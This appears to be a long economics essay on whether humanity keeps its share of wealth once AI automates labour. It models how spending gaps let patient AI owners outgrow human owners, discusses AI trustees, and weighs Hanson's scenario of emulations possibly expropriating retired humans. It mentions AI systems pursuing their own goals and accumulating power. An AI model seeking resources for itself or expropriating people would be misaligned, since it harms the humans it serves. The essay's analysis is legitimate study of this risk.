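# Can humanity keep its share of an AI economy by owning capital and appointing AI trustees?

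## The idea of living on capital when machines do the work

People get income mainly by working for wages or by owning something that earns money. Economists call the work labour and almost everything else that helps produce goods capital, including machines, buildings, software, data centres and, loosely, land and patents. The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to owners, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent historically. Most people therefore live mainly on wages. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

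A rentier lives on income from property rather than work. How fast a rentier's wealth grows depends on the return, which is what a unit of wealth earns in a year after wear and tear, and on saving, which is the income the rentier doesn't spend. A rentier who has $1 million, earns a 5 percent return and spends $30,000 ends the year with $1,020,000, and earns the next year's return on that larger sum.

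Full automation means that producing what people value no longer takes human labour, so nearly all income goes to capital. Humanity as a whole would then have to live on income from capital. AI systems could also come to control wealth for goals of their own, and might spend a smaller fraction of it than people spend of theirs. The quantity at stake is the human share, meaning the fraction of all wealth that humans control or that serves purposes they endorse.

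### Why wages might stop mattering

Until now, accumulating capital has tended to help workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, the return on them falls and wages rise. Trammell argues that this kept inequality from widening without limit as the rich accumulated capital. That limit depends on machines needing people. Once robots can do the workers' part too, an additional robot can be productive without an additional worker.

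In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power, or compute, into every kind of useful work. He assumes that people, computers or both can do each task, that replacing a unit of human work takes a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (energy, food, science), from supplementary work, which need not (crafts, hospitality, perhaps academic economics). In the model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never expand it fast enough. People may keep some supplementary work where their wages are too low to make automation worth the compute.

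If all work is bottleneck work, total output Y ends up as

Y = A × (Q + L)

where Q is the economy's compute, L is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour's share of income is then L / (Q + L). Since Q grows and L does not, the share tends to zero. Where people keep some supplementary work, the same fraction is a ceiling on labour's share.

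That result is about the long-run limit and doesn't include a date. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all of today's computers combined, and perhaps 10^54 for computers in the very long run. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of today's computers. If computers reach 10^54, those brains would have less than one part in 10^26 of the computers' power, even at the high estimate. Comparing computers with brains this way is crude, and if a computer needs fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, computers would overtake people sooner.

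Wages can be good even when the labour share is near zero. Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, provided compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. If a few workers left the wider economy and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wage. If the wider economy paid them less than that, total output would rise when they left. A competitive market leaves no such gains to be made, so it must pay them at least the old wage. This is no longer guaranteed if the workers who leave also need land or energy, because they would have to compete with the machines for it. The result also applies only to workers' total earnings, so a worker whose last unautomated task disappears can take a sudden pay cut.

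In Robin Hanson's older, grimmer model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages can fall about as fast as computer prices and may drop below what a human needs to live. Restrepo's model has a unit of compute keep its value however much compute there is. Hanson instead assumes diminishing returns and ever cheaper hardware, so a worker's wage follows the falling price of the machine that could do the job. Both economists conclude that wages are no longer tied to the size of the economy, unless people place a special value on work that only humans can do.

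That last condition is where most of the dispute lies. Part of the appeal of a concert is that people are playing. The economist Alex Imas, in an interview with Patel, calls such goods and services the relational sector, and expects them to stay scarce when much else does not. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how far a mild taste of this kind could go. Let a person's satisfaction be

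u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine goods can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Yet once K is large, another doubling of it adds almost nothing, while human hours stay as scarce as ever. Spending drifts towards the humans, and labour's share rises towards 100 percent.

Trammell thinks this probably will not happen, mainly because the goods that make up K change over time. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and spend their growing incomes on songs, but new goods such as cars and telephones appeared instead. Time also matters, since people can't spend an evening at a human concert and also spend it enjoying the impressive things machines offer. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation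 currently total less than 0.6 percent of American GDP.

Restrepo replies instead that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and never tires. But if customers are paying for a human performer, no amount of compute can supply one, and the assumption of a finite replacement cost fails. Trammell is more convincing because he accepts this point and still expects labour's share to fall. Human-made services will probably slow the decline. They could even hold labour's share up without helping most people, if the money goes to a few stars.

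### Christiano's model of who ends up with the capital

If income comes from capital, it matters who holds the capital and for how long. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) starts from a simple model in which this year's resources produce most of next year's, and whoever controls resources also controls, by default, what they produce. He then describes control in terms of values rather than people. A value controls a resource if the resource is being used to serve it, and a value can be anything from a moral theory to one person's self-interest.

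If everyone reinvested everything, the world's resources would grow but each person's share would stay the same. Someone with one percent today would still have one percent in a thousand years. But some people's values favor spending now, and the resources they consume can't produce anything next year. Their share shrinks relative to that of people who care mostly about the future, until very patient people hold nearly everything. The distribution then stays that way for as long as they remain patient.

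Christiano calls this model naïve and says it does not fit the facts. Savings rates are far below 100 percent, and the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago is a poor guide to today's. He argues that people have always been the most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. A movement supported by 1 percent of people today cannot count on the support of 1 percent of their grandchildren. An owner of 1 percent of the world's capital has received only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output has gone to wages. Governments also tax large fortunes and redistribute the proceeds. Each time an owner dies, the money passes to managers and heirs whose aims are slightly different.

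Machine intelligence could reverse all of this. Builders may be able to set a machine's values directly, so that 1 percent of this year's machines produces 1 percent of next year's. When machines are the workforce, the owner of 1 percent of the capital also owns 1 percent of the workers and collects their wages. Machines that can argue as persuasively as people may win political representation. Someone whose fortune includes a proportionate number of machine voters would then have no special reason to fear redistribution. A machine managing the fortune could share the founder's aims exactly and stay in the post indefinitely.

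Christiano argues that bad luck would not restore the old turnover in wealth either. Losses that benefit nobody only lower everyone's growth rate. If a loss benefits a lucky bystander, it raises the payoff to being a bystander, but in a machine economy owners can own the bystanders too.

Some of these reversals are better supported than others. The one about wages follows almost by definition from full automation. The ones about values and managers depend on people learning to build machines that reliably keep the aims their makers gave them, which Christiano says will "probably, eventually" be possible. The political one is a guess about future constitutions. He considers the overall conclusion, which he calls a "crystallization of influence", plausible but far from certain. He also warns that the same transition could shift much of the world's influence to machines with alien values just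 before the distribution of influence becomes fixed.

In the model, people keep their share only if they reinvest as much as everyone else, so anyone who spends their returns to live on, as a retiree does, would lose share.

### Hanson's retired species

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pictures humanity in retirement. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a world of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Because ems are cheap to copy, they multiply rapidly and their wages fall to subsistence. The typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans cannot compete and must all retire at once. But they start out owning all the capital, which doubles along with the economy, so collectively they get very rich very fast. People who own little besides their ability to work starve unless they have arranged insurance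 or sharing beforehand. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes much the same future with ordinary robots, where humans live on stock, patents and real estate.

The arrangement depends on property law. Hanson argues that workers today do not kill pensioners and take their savings partly because both groups rely on the same institutions, and that ems might leave humans in peace for the same reason. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in one human year, and that if each em generation had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk per human year would be around 40 percent. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand em-years per calendar year and 25 years to a generation, the risk is nearer 18 percent, which is still too high for humans to rely on their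 capital for long. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

Hanson says very little about how the human share would change over time. In the exchange with Caplan, he writes that humans "could for a while own most of the em world", which suggests a decline, but he gives no rate or cause. In the talk on ems, the capital that humans own grows as fast as the economy, which taken literally means that their share never falls. In the older growth model, income per human can soar "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital", but Hanson assumes this constant fraction and does not derive it. His forecast also ends with the em era, which lasts a year or two, and he declines to say what follows.

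Hanson also claims that ems on subsistence wages can save almost nothing, so at first only the few ems who got rich would rival human owners. In the longer run, he expects competition to favour those who care about the distant future and can plan for it, a prediction he repeats in *Abstract Views Are Coming* on Overcoming Bias. This suggests that retired humans' share would fall unless they turn out to be the patient ones.

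### Comfort, a constant fraction and a say

Whether any of this is bad news depends on what people want from their capital, and the literature tends to run three aims together.

Comfort means having enough food, housing, medicine and leisure, however much anyone else has. Growth can make humans comfortable even as their share of the economy falls. If human holdings double nine times while the whole economy doubles ten times, humans become 512 times richer and the economy grows 1,024 times larger, so the human share halves. Hanson expects this kind of comfort when he writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that humanity's retirement income should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a world of far more capable robots.

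A constant fraction of wealth measures how much humans own relative to other owners. This matters wherever owners bid against one another for things that growth cannot multiply, such as land or political influence. Someone whose wealth has grown 512-fold can still be outbid by a neighbour whose wealth has grown 2,000-fold. The fraction also describes humanity as a whole, so humans could hold 90 percent of all wealth while most individuals held none.

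A say over the long-run future is also different, because it concerns what the wealth will be used for centuries from now and whether people living today would recognise those purposes as theirs. Christiano's model is about this kind of say, since it is based on values rather than legal ownership. Voters with no capital can have a say through law, and heirs with a lot of capital can lose their say if their managers stop following their wishes.

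Keeping a steady share of the economy also competes with living well on the returns, because people can't reinvest the returns they spend. A fund that reinvests everything for a thousand years may keep its share, but it feeds nobody in the meantime.

Two proposals try to solve this problem. Under direct ownership, people hold productive assets personally or through funds and governments, and spend little enough to keep their share of the economy. Under delegation, they hand their wealth to AI trustees, which manage it over a long horizon for purposes humans have endorsed. Supporters hope that these trustees can copy whatever a rival AI does to get ahead, which is known as the strategy-stealing assumption. Direct ownership relies on people being patient enough to limit their own spending. An AI trustee can limit it for them, but they must be able to tell whether the trustee is still working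 for them, and every dollar it pays out for their comfort is a dollar it does not reinvest.

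## Calculating how fast spending shrinks the human share

A payout from a fund costs its owner more than the amount paid, because the money would have earned compound returns. How much the payout shrinks humanity's share of the economy depends on how much the other owners spend. Let H be the wealth of all humans and A the wealth of all AI owners, meaning AI systems that control wealth for goals of their own. Suppose that nobody earns wages and that both groups earn the same return, r. Each year humans spend a fraction c_H of their wealth and AI owners spend a fraction c_A of theirs. Spending here means using up resources without producing more, so it includes a restaurant meal or a computation that an AI system runs only because it values the result, but not building a factory.

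### The odds formula

Human wealth grows at the rate r − c_H, and AI owners' wealth at r − c_A. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, H/A. A human share of 90 percent, for example, means odds of 9 to 1. The odds grow or shrink at the difference between the two growth rates:

(r − c_H) − (r − c_A) = −(c_H − c_A) = −Δ

Here Δ is the spending gap, the human spending rate minus the AI owners' rate. After t years,

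odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(−Δt)

and the human share is odds / (1 + odds). The return has dropped out, so a richer economy does nothing by itself to slow the decline. If AI owners also earned more than humans, the difference in returns would add to Δ point for point.

Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and spend 4 percent of theirs a year, while AI owners spend 0.5 percent of theirs. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, because nobody has measured an AI owner's spending rate. The gap, Δ, is then 3.5 points, and the ratio of human to AI wealth halves about every 20 years. The human share falls to 50 percent after about 63 years, 10 percent after 126 and 1 percent after 194. If AI owners spent at a higher rate than people, Δ would be negative and the human share would rise. If a positive gap lasts forever, the human share approaches zero, which is the logic behind Frank Ramsey's conjecture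 that the most patient owner ends up with everything.

The decline starts slowly. The human share, s, falls at a rate of Δ × s × (1 − s), which is about 0.3 percentage points a year when humans hold 90 percent and almost 0.9 points when they hold half. Starting from 90 percent, humans would still hold 86 percent after ten years, so the decline might not look like much of a problem.

Relative to all other wealth, humans who start with 99 percent own eleven times as much as humans who start with 90 percent, but their share falls to half only 68 years later. Cutting human spending from 4 percent to 2 percent delays that point by 84 years.

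Humans can grow richer even as their share falls. At a return of 10 percent, human wealth and spending both grow 6 percent a year. By the time the human share has fallen from 90 to 50 percent, humans are 43 times richer and AI owners are 390 times richer, so someone who wants only comfort has little reason to worry about the 63-year figure. Human wealth grows when r is above 4 percent, stays constant at 4 percent, and shrinks below that. Population growth of 1 percent a year takes a percentage point off the growth of each person's budget but doesn't change the human share.

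The return does affect how much of their share humans lose each time the economy doubles. Suppose the share that matters is the one humans hold once total wealth has grown a millionfold, perhaps because growth reaches physical limits around then. At a 10 percent return, that growth takes about 169 years and humans end up with roughly 2 percent. At a 100 percent return, it takes 14 years and they still have more than 84 percent. Trammell expects returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent, so the second case is worth considering. But it assumes that people who earn 100 percent a year on their wealth still spend only 4 percent of it.

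### When spending does not keep up with wealth

The odds formula has people spend a constant fraction of their wealth, so someone who becomes a hundred times richer spends a hundred times more. Suppose instead that they spend a fixed amount C every year. Their wealth W then changes at the rate rW − C, which gives

W(t) = C/r + (W(0) − C/r) × e^(rt)

The two terms are like two accounts. The first holds C/r, and its return pays for all the spending forever. The second holds everything else and grows at the full return because nothing is withdrawn from it.

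Suppose humans start with wealth of 100 and spend a fixed 4 a year. At a 10 percent return, the first account must hold 40 to fund that spending, which leaves 60 to grow. At a 30 percent return, it must hold only 13, which leaves 87. The first account soon becomes a negligible part of the total. Compared with an owner who spends nothing, humans take a one-time loss equal to their annual spending divided by the rate of return (C/r), and after that they keep pace. If humans began with 90 percent of the world's wealth and AI owners spent nothing, the human share would settle at 84 percent with 10 percent returns and at 89 percent with 30 percent returns. If humans instead spent 4 percent of their wealth every year, their share would go to zero in both cases.

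Humans on a fixed budget do even better if the AI owners spend 0.5 percent of their wealth. At a 10 percent return, human spending drops below 0.5 percent of human wealth after about 25 years, and the human share rises from then on.

Few people would accept a fixed budget forever while the economy doubled every seven years, and a growing population would need a growing budget. If spending starts at C and grows at a rate g, the first account must contain C/(r − g), because it has to grow as well as pay out. With C = 4 and a 10 percent return, spending that grows 2 percent a year requires 50 and leaves humans with half their original claim. At 5 percent growth it requires 80 and leaves a fifth. At 6 percent it requires all 100, and wealth and spending both grow 6 percent a year indefinitely, as in the earlier case of spending 4 percent of wealth.

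If spending grows any faster than that, the fund runs out. The date is

T = ln[C / (C − (r − g) × W(0))] / (r − g)

With a 10 percent return and spending that grows 7 percent a year, the money lasts 46 years. It also lasts 46 years with a 3 percent return and flat spending, because the return r and spending growth g affect the result only through their difference, r − g. If spending growth equals the return, the money lasts W(0)/C, or 25 years.

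High returns therefore let people spend much more while losing little of their share, as long as their wants grow more slowly than their capital. At a 30 percent return, a budget that grows 5 percent a year reduces humans' claim by only 16 percent. Such a budget doubles every 14 years, which would be a very rapid rise in living standards compared with most of history.

### Why higher returns can raise spending

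A person offered a 30 percent return might not want to stick to a budget that grows 5 percent a year. Economists usually model the choice between spending and saving with two numbers. One is the discount rate ρ, which measures how much less people value satisfaction for each year they must wait for it. The other is relative risk aversion γ, which also measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as a person consumes more. With γ = 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter of what it was.

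Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, solve the simplest version of this model, in which a household lives for ever, earns a constant wage w and has wealth a. The household's best plan is to save

(r − ρ)/γ × (a + w/r)

each year. The term w/r is what the future wages are worth today. With full automation w is zero, so the household saves (r − ρ)/γ of its wealth and spends the rest of its return:

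c = r − (r − ρ)/γ = (ρ + (γ − 1)r)/γ

For γ = 2 and ρ = 2 percent, this gives a spending rate of 3.5 percent when returns are 5 percent, 11 percent when returns are 20 percent, and 51 percent when returns are 100 percent.

A higher return encourages saving by making waiting more profitable. It also encourages spending now, because the saver will be richer later and will value an extra dollar less. When γ is 1, these effects cancel and c equals ρ whatever the return. When γ is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so a higher return raises c.

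AI owners with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 percent spend 0.5 percent of their wealth each year at any return. If returns are 20 percent and humans have the preferences above, the spending gap is 10.5 points, and the human share falls from 90 to 50 percent in 21 years instead of 63. Humans still get more than six times richer over those 21 years. High returns reduced the share of wealth needed to cover a fixed budget, but here they make the human share fall faster.

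This depends on humans and AI owners having different values of γ. If both have γ = 2 and differ only in their discount rates, the gap is (ρ_H − ρ_A)/γ, or 0.75 percentage points, and again doesn't depend on returns. The human share then takes almost 300 years to fall from 90 to 50 percent. But it is easy to imagine an AI owner with a much lower γ. A system that wants to make as many of something as possible may value the billionth as much as the first, in which case it has no reason to start making them while its capital grows faster than ρ. For low enough γ and high enough returns, the formula gives a negative spending rate. In the model, the owner then always gains by waiting another year, so no plan is best.

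Some evidence suggests that people respond to returns as if γ were above 1. Marius Ring's *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* compares Norwegian households on either side of geographic boundaries where assessed taxable wealth jumps. A wealth tax lowers the return an owner keeps, but each extra krone of tax raised annual net financial saving by 3.76 kroner. If people save more when returns fall, they may well save less when returns rise. But these households funded the extra saving mainly by earning more from work. Rentiers in an automated economy could not do that, so the Norwegian result is better evidence of how hard people will work to protect their savings than of how much rentiers would spend.

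### How spending changes as people get richer

The textbook formula also predicts that rich and poor households save the same fraction of their income. Whether they do depends on how income is defined. Fagereng and colleagues used tax records covering everyone in Norway from 2005 to 2015. Leaving out capital gains, the typical household with positive wealth saved about 7 percent of its income, and the figure hardly varied between the modestly well-off and the very rich. With capital gains included, the saving rate rose from around zero for households with no wealth to 35 percent for the richest 1 percent. The rich owned shares and houses that went up in price and kept them, which the researchers call "saving by holding".

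If people keep this habit, the human share could depend on whether returns come as dividends or as rising share prices. Suppose owners spend 93 percent of the cash they receive and none of their capital gains. If a 20 percent return comes entirely as dividends, they spend 18.6 percent of their wealth a year, and their odds against AI owners who spend 0.5 percent halve in less than four years. If only 2 points come as dividends and 18 as rising share prices, they spend under 2 percent, and the odds take about 50 years to halve. This extrapolates far beyond the Norwegian evidence, since owners whose wealth doubled every few years would surely sell some of it. Still, the calculation suggests that the dividend policies of AI companies could matter as much as the patience of their shareholders.

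American results look similar. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, followed the same households through a national survey from 2001 to 2021. Earlier American studies compared whoever was in a wealth group one year with whoever was in it the next, which distorts the result because households move between groups. Saving as a fraction of income rose steeply with wealth, and capital gains made up over 80 percent of saving in the top tenth. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, counted pensions and Social Security as wealth and compared wealth with lifetime earnings. They found that the rich do save more, but the steep rise begins only in the top few tenths of lifetime earners. Excluding unrealised gains makes this rise smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The pattern may also have strengthened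 over time, because Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, find that saving by the American top 1 percent has surged since the 1980s.

The odds depend on how fast wealth grows, however, and a high saving rate out of income doesn't guarantee fast growth. Van Langenhove finds much smaller differences between households in wealth growth than in saving rates. Households just below the middle of the wealth distribution added about 12 percent to their wealth, those further up about 8 percent, and the top fifth 10 to 11 percent. In Sweden and Norway, the rate falls as wealth rises. So rich households have not been pulling away from the middle nearly as fast as the saving rates might suggest.

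Wages probably explain much of this. A household with $100,000 in the bank and a $70,000 salary can add 10 percent to its wealth by saving a seventh of its pay. Without the salary, the household would have to live on its $100,000. Trammell argues that once nearly all income comes from capital, any lasting difference in saving rates, whatever its cause, makes incomes diverge without limit. The American and Scandinavian figures come from economies where wages still limit this divergence, so they make a fully automated economy look more stable than it would be.

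#### Between a fixed budget and a fixed fraction

Two other papers estimate how fast spending rises with resources. Straub (2019), in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income*, finds that American households with 10 percent more long-run labour income consume only about 7 percent more. Ma and Toda (2025), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, study people who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. If the value of additional wealth falls more slowly than the value of additional consumption, spending by the very rich is roughly proportional to W^α, where W is wealth and α is below 1, so the fraction of wealth they spend falls towards zero as they get richer. Ma and Toda estimate α at about 0.41 from how much more concentrated wealth is than consumption at the top. At that value, someone ten times as rich would spend about 2.6 times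 as much.

The two-account calculation extends to this case. If spending is proportional to W^α, then W^(1−α) behaves just like a fund with fixed spending. Compared with an owner who spends nothing, humans eventually keep the fraction

(1 − c₀/r)^(1/(1−α))

of their claim, where c₀ is the fraction of wealth they spend at the start and r is larger than c₀. Setting α to zero gives back the fixed budget. As α approaches 1, the fraction kept goes to zero. The table starts humans at 90 percent of all wealth and 4 percent spending, and has AI owners spend nothing. Straub's figure describes labour income and not wealth, so that row is only an illustration.

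| Spending pattern | Spending when wealth doubles | Claim kept at r = 10% | Final human share | Claim kept at r = 30% | Final human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount (α = 0) | unchanged | 60% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Ma and Toda (α = 0.41) | × 1.33 | 42% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Straub (α = 0.7) | × 1.62 | 18% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Fixed fraction (α = 1) | × 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anything below strict proportionality makes the loss limited instead of unlimited. Both estimates are well below 1, so humans may seem fairly safe.

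But the estimates compare richer people with poorer people at the same time, while the table depends on what happens when everyone gets richer together. A millionaire may save a lot because they have far more than their neighbours. If the neighbours become millionaires too, the same person may feel ordinary and spend accordingly. Straub's simplest model includes a term that lets saving depend on being rich relative to others, so the average saving rate need not rise as the whole economy grows. Ma and Toda likewise measure wealth relative to a growing economy. People in rich countries today have many times the income of their ancestors in 1800, and they still spend most of it. That is hard to reconcile with α = 0.41 for humanity as a whole, and it suggests that it is safer to assume ordinary households spend close to a fixed fraction.

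Rich households own most of the capital, though. By Trammell's figures, the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of household-held public stock, and the next 9 percent own another 39 percent. The human share therefore depends mainly on what a small number of very rich people do, and their spending seems to lag behind their wealth.

A minority of humans who spend little can also keep the human share from falling to zero. Suppose humans hold 90 percent of all wealth, and a tenth of this belongs to people who spend 0.5 percent a year, as the AI owners do, while all other humans spend 4 percent. After 63 years the human share is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent if all humans spent 4 percent. It eventually settles at 47 percent instead of zero. By then the low spenders and their heirs own practically all human wealth, and most humans have almost no share of the economy,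 although even they can keep getting richer in absolute terms.

### A one-time loss or a continuing one

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the possibility that AI systems care more about the distant future than people do. If humans can copy a rival AI's strategy, they should be able to match its flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use can be decided later. Humans who would rather consume now seem to be an exception, so Christiano suggests looking only at the part of human preferences that concerns the long term. The wealth serving those preferences is less than total human wealth, which gives AI systems a one-time advantage. After that, humans can invest this wealth as patiently as AI systems invest theirs.

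Suppose AI owners start with 1 percent of the world's resources and humans devote a tenth of their 99 percent to the long term. Once humans have spent the rest, the AI owners hold 1 part in 10.9, or about 9 percent. Their share has grown ninefold, but it grows no further. Or suppose humans hold 90 percent, put half of it in a fund they never spend, and spend all of the other half. If AI owners also spend nothing, the human share settles at 45/55, or about 82 percent. This is the two-account calculation again, except that the spending account falls to zero.

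In the comments under the post, the writer Wei Dai called this "too glib". Dai argued that if people would, after careful thought, wish they had given much more weight to the long term, then consuming resources early was a mistake, and even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value. Dai also doubted that the advantage would be one-time, and worried that an AI assistant that defers to its user's short-term wishes would carry out the user's mistakes while rival AIs made none.

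Christiano largely conceded the worry about people. He said he worries that they may not understand or care about the long term, and that AI may give them new ways to get it wrong. Someone might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That is worse than spending them, because the AI would keep using them to compete with everyone else. On deference, he said the short-term wish he has in mind is something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an instruction to start a particular company.

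Christiano and Dai are partly answering different questions. Christiano is right that if humans invest a fixed part of their wealth as patiently as the AI owners invest theirs, that part will keep pace. Dai is right that a one-time loss can still be enormous. If humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and reserve half of theirs for the long term, their share falls to 82 percent. It falls to 47 percent if they reserve a tenth, and to 8 percent if they reserve a hundredth. We can't tell from the argument which of these to expect.

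The weaker point in Christiano's argument is the "one-time" assumption, which requires people to divide their wealth once and never reopen the decision. Suppose each generation inherits the long-term fund, decides that half is plenty for the distant future, and spends the rest. Each decision looks like a single, bounded sacrifice, but it halves the odds, so a human share that starts at 90 percent falls to 53 percent after three generations and 36 percent after four. If a generation lasts 30 years, this is equivalent to a spending gap of 2.3 points in the original odds formula. An AI owner that keeps the same goals and never dies doesn't face this recurring temptation.

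A fund that nobody may ever spend avoids this problem, but people presumably want to use the money eventually. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued in a talk that good values may be inherently uncompetitive against a "locust-like" pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. In the odds formula, an owner who wants only growth has a spending rate of zero forever. Humans can match that rate while they are willing to wait, but each time they spend some of the fund on what they care about, they lose share to that owner.

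## Whether the most patient owner ends up with everything

The odds formula takes the spending rates of humans and AI owners as given, but economists have a theory of where such differences lead. Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* by guessing what would happen in a society where some people discount the future more heavily than others. It would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". As Mitra and Sorger point out in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013), Ramsey's argument covered only a society that had already reached a steady state. Economists have since attached his name to a stronger claim, that the most patient owners end up with all the wealth however it is divided at the start.

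### Why the return falls to the most patient household's discount rate

Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in 1980. The households in his model own capital, earn wages and cannot borrow. They live forever, which represents families whose heirs want what their parents wanted. Becker showed that this economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household spends exactly its wages.

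The result depends on a return that falls as capital accumulates. Households save while the return is above their discount rate and run down their capital while it is below. Suppose one household discounts the future at 1 percent a year and everyone else at 4 percent. At a return of 6 percent they all save, so capital accumulates and the return falls. When it reaches 4 percent most households stop saving, but the patient one carries on, which pushes the return lower still. The others now spend more than they earn. The return stops falling only at 1 percent, where the patient household no longer gains by saving more. In symbols, the capital stock K* in the steady state satisfies

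f′(K*) = ρ₁ + δ

where f′(K*) is the extra output from one more unit of capital, ρ₁ is the lowest discount rate in the economy and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

Impatient households use up their savings by following their own preferences, without anyone cheating them. Suppose a household has a discount rate of 4 percent, $500,000 in savings and a wage of $50,000, in an economy where the return is already down to 1 percent. If its γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1, its best plan is to spend a little over $100,000 in the first year and slightly less each year after that. The savings run out after about 24 years, and from then on the household lives on its wage.

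Becker's proof left open whether an economy ever reaches this steady state. Mitra and Sorger proved that it does, in a version of the model where time runs continuously, as it did in Ramsey's. From any starting point, there is a date after which the most patient household owns everything. This is true even if that household starts with no capital, since it can save out of its wages. A tiny difference in patience is enough, although it presumably takes longer than a large one. The other households do even worse if they can borrow against their future wages. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that in that case they eventually consume nothing.

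### Removing wages and falling returns

Two of these assumptions fail under full automation. Human households have no wages, and the return need not fall as capital accumulates.

Wages speed up the loss of capital but soften its consequences. The household in the example could let its savings run out because it still had $50,000 a year to live on. Without the wage, it would spend 4 percent of its savings, or $20,000, in the first year. Its wealth would shrink by 3 percent a year, halving about every 23 years but never quite reaching zero. The finite date in Mitra and Sorger's theorem therefore depends on the household earning wages. Without them, it would have nothing else to live on as its wealth declined.

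If the return r stays above the impatient owners' discount rate ρ, their wealth still grows at (r − ρ)/γ. It grows more slowly than the patient owners' wealth, so their share shrinks, but they do not fall toward subsistence. Ramsey's conjecture predicts that impatient owners' share and living standards both fall, but in a fully automated economy with steady returns, only their share does.

Steady returns may not last, however. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5 percent and expect it to rise to 100 percent if the economy fills the world with solar panels and robot factories. More machines would then add little, and the return could fall towards the discount rate of the most patient owner, as in Becker's model. If that owner were an AI system with a discount rate of 0.5 percent, and humans had a discount rate of 2 percent and γ = 2, human wealth would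 shrink by 0.75 percent a year. This would not be an urgent problem, since people who had become a thousand times richer during the boom would take about 920 years to lose all of that gain, but they would then have no wages to fall back on.

### When less patient owners keep some capital

Economists have found several ways for less patient households to hold on to wealth, and most of them turn out to rely on wages.

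Mitra and Sorger's theorem fails if households make decisions once per period instead of continuously, because the economy can then cycle. In an example by Michael Stern, every household, however impatient, holds a substantial amount of capital again and again, forever. But Becker and Ciprian Foias proved in 1987 that the capital of every household except the most patient one must also keep returning to zero. Households can recover from zero only by saving part of their wages, so people without wages could not recover as the households in Stern's example do.

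In Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey's model, the most patient owner doesn't necessarily end up with everything, because discount rates aren't fixed. People become less patient as their prospects improve, so the poor save and the rich spend until everybody with the same preferences has the same wealth. This would protect the human share only if AI owners also became less patient as they got richer. If only humans did, their share would fall faster. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, doubt that even people behave this way, because wealthy people show no tendency to accumulate less as they get richer, and the Norwegian tax records support this doubt.

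Andolfatto and Redekop instead rely on death. In their model, a fixed fraction of people die each period, and each leaves everything to an heir whose patience is drawn at random. Sooner or later a saver's fortune passes to a spender, so no family stays ahead permanently. This works only if every owner dies. An AI owner that kept its goals indefinitely would never pass its fortune to a spender. The turnover would even hurt humans as a group, because it would break up the fortunes of the patient minority who could otherwise keep the human share from approaching zero. Stefanski and Trew (2019) argue, by contrast, that patience runs in families and that patient people have more children, so populations become more patient over time. They use this to explain a decline in interest rates over millennia, but the process is far too slow to rescue the human share.

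Population growth is the most interesting exception because it doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy in which new people keep arriving with no wealth and existing households don't take them into account. If capital and labour are substitutes, the economy has a single steady state in per-person terms. In that state, depending on conditions, either the most patient people own everything or some less patient people keep capital too.

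Dilution probably explains why. Each newcomer lowers the amount of capital per person, so patient owners must keep saving to maintain it, and they will do that only if the return stays above their discount rate. If they discount at 1 percent and the return settles at 2.5 percent, someone who discounts at 2 percent will also save, but someone who discounts at 4 percent will not.

This result almost certainly depends on people earning wages. Someone who starts with nothing can acquire capital only from earnings or gifts, and under full automation there are no earnings. Bouché and Pakhnin also find that public debt, a subsidy to capital or a tax on labour income can move the economy from the outcome where the most patient own everything to the one where others keep a part. The tax would do little under full automation, because there would be no labour income to tax.

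### Saving to get ahead of the machines

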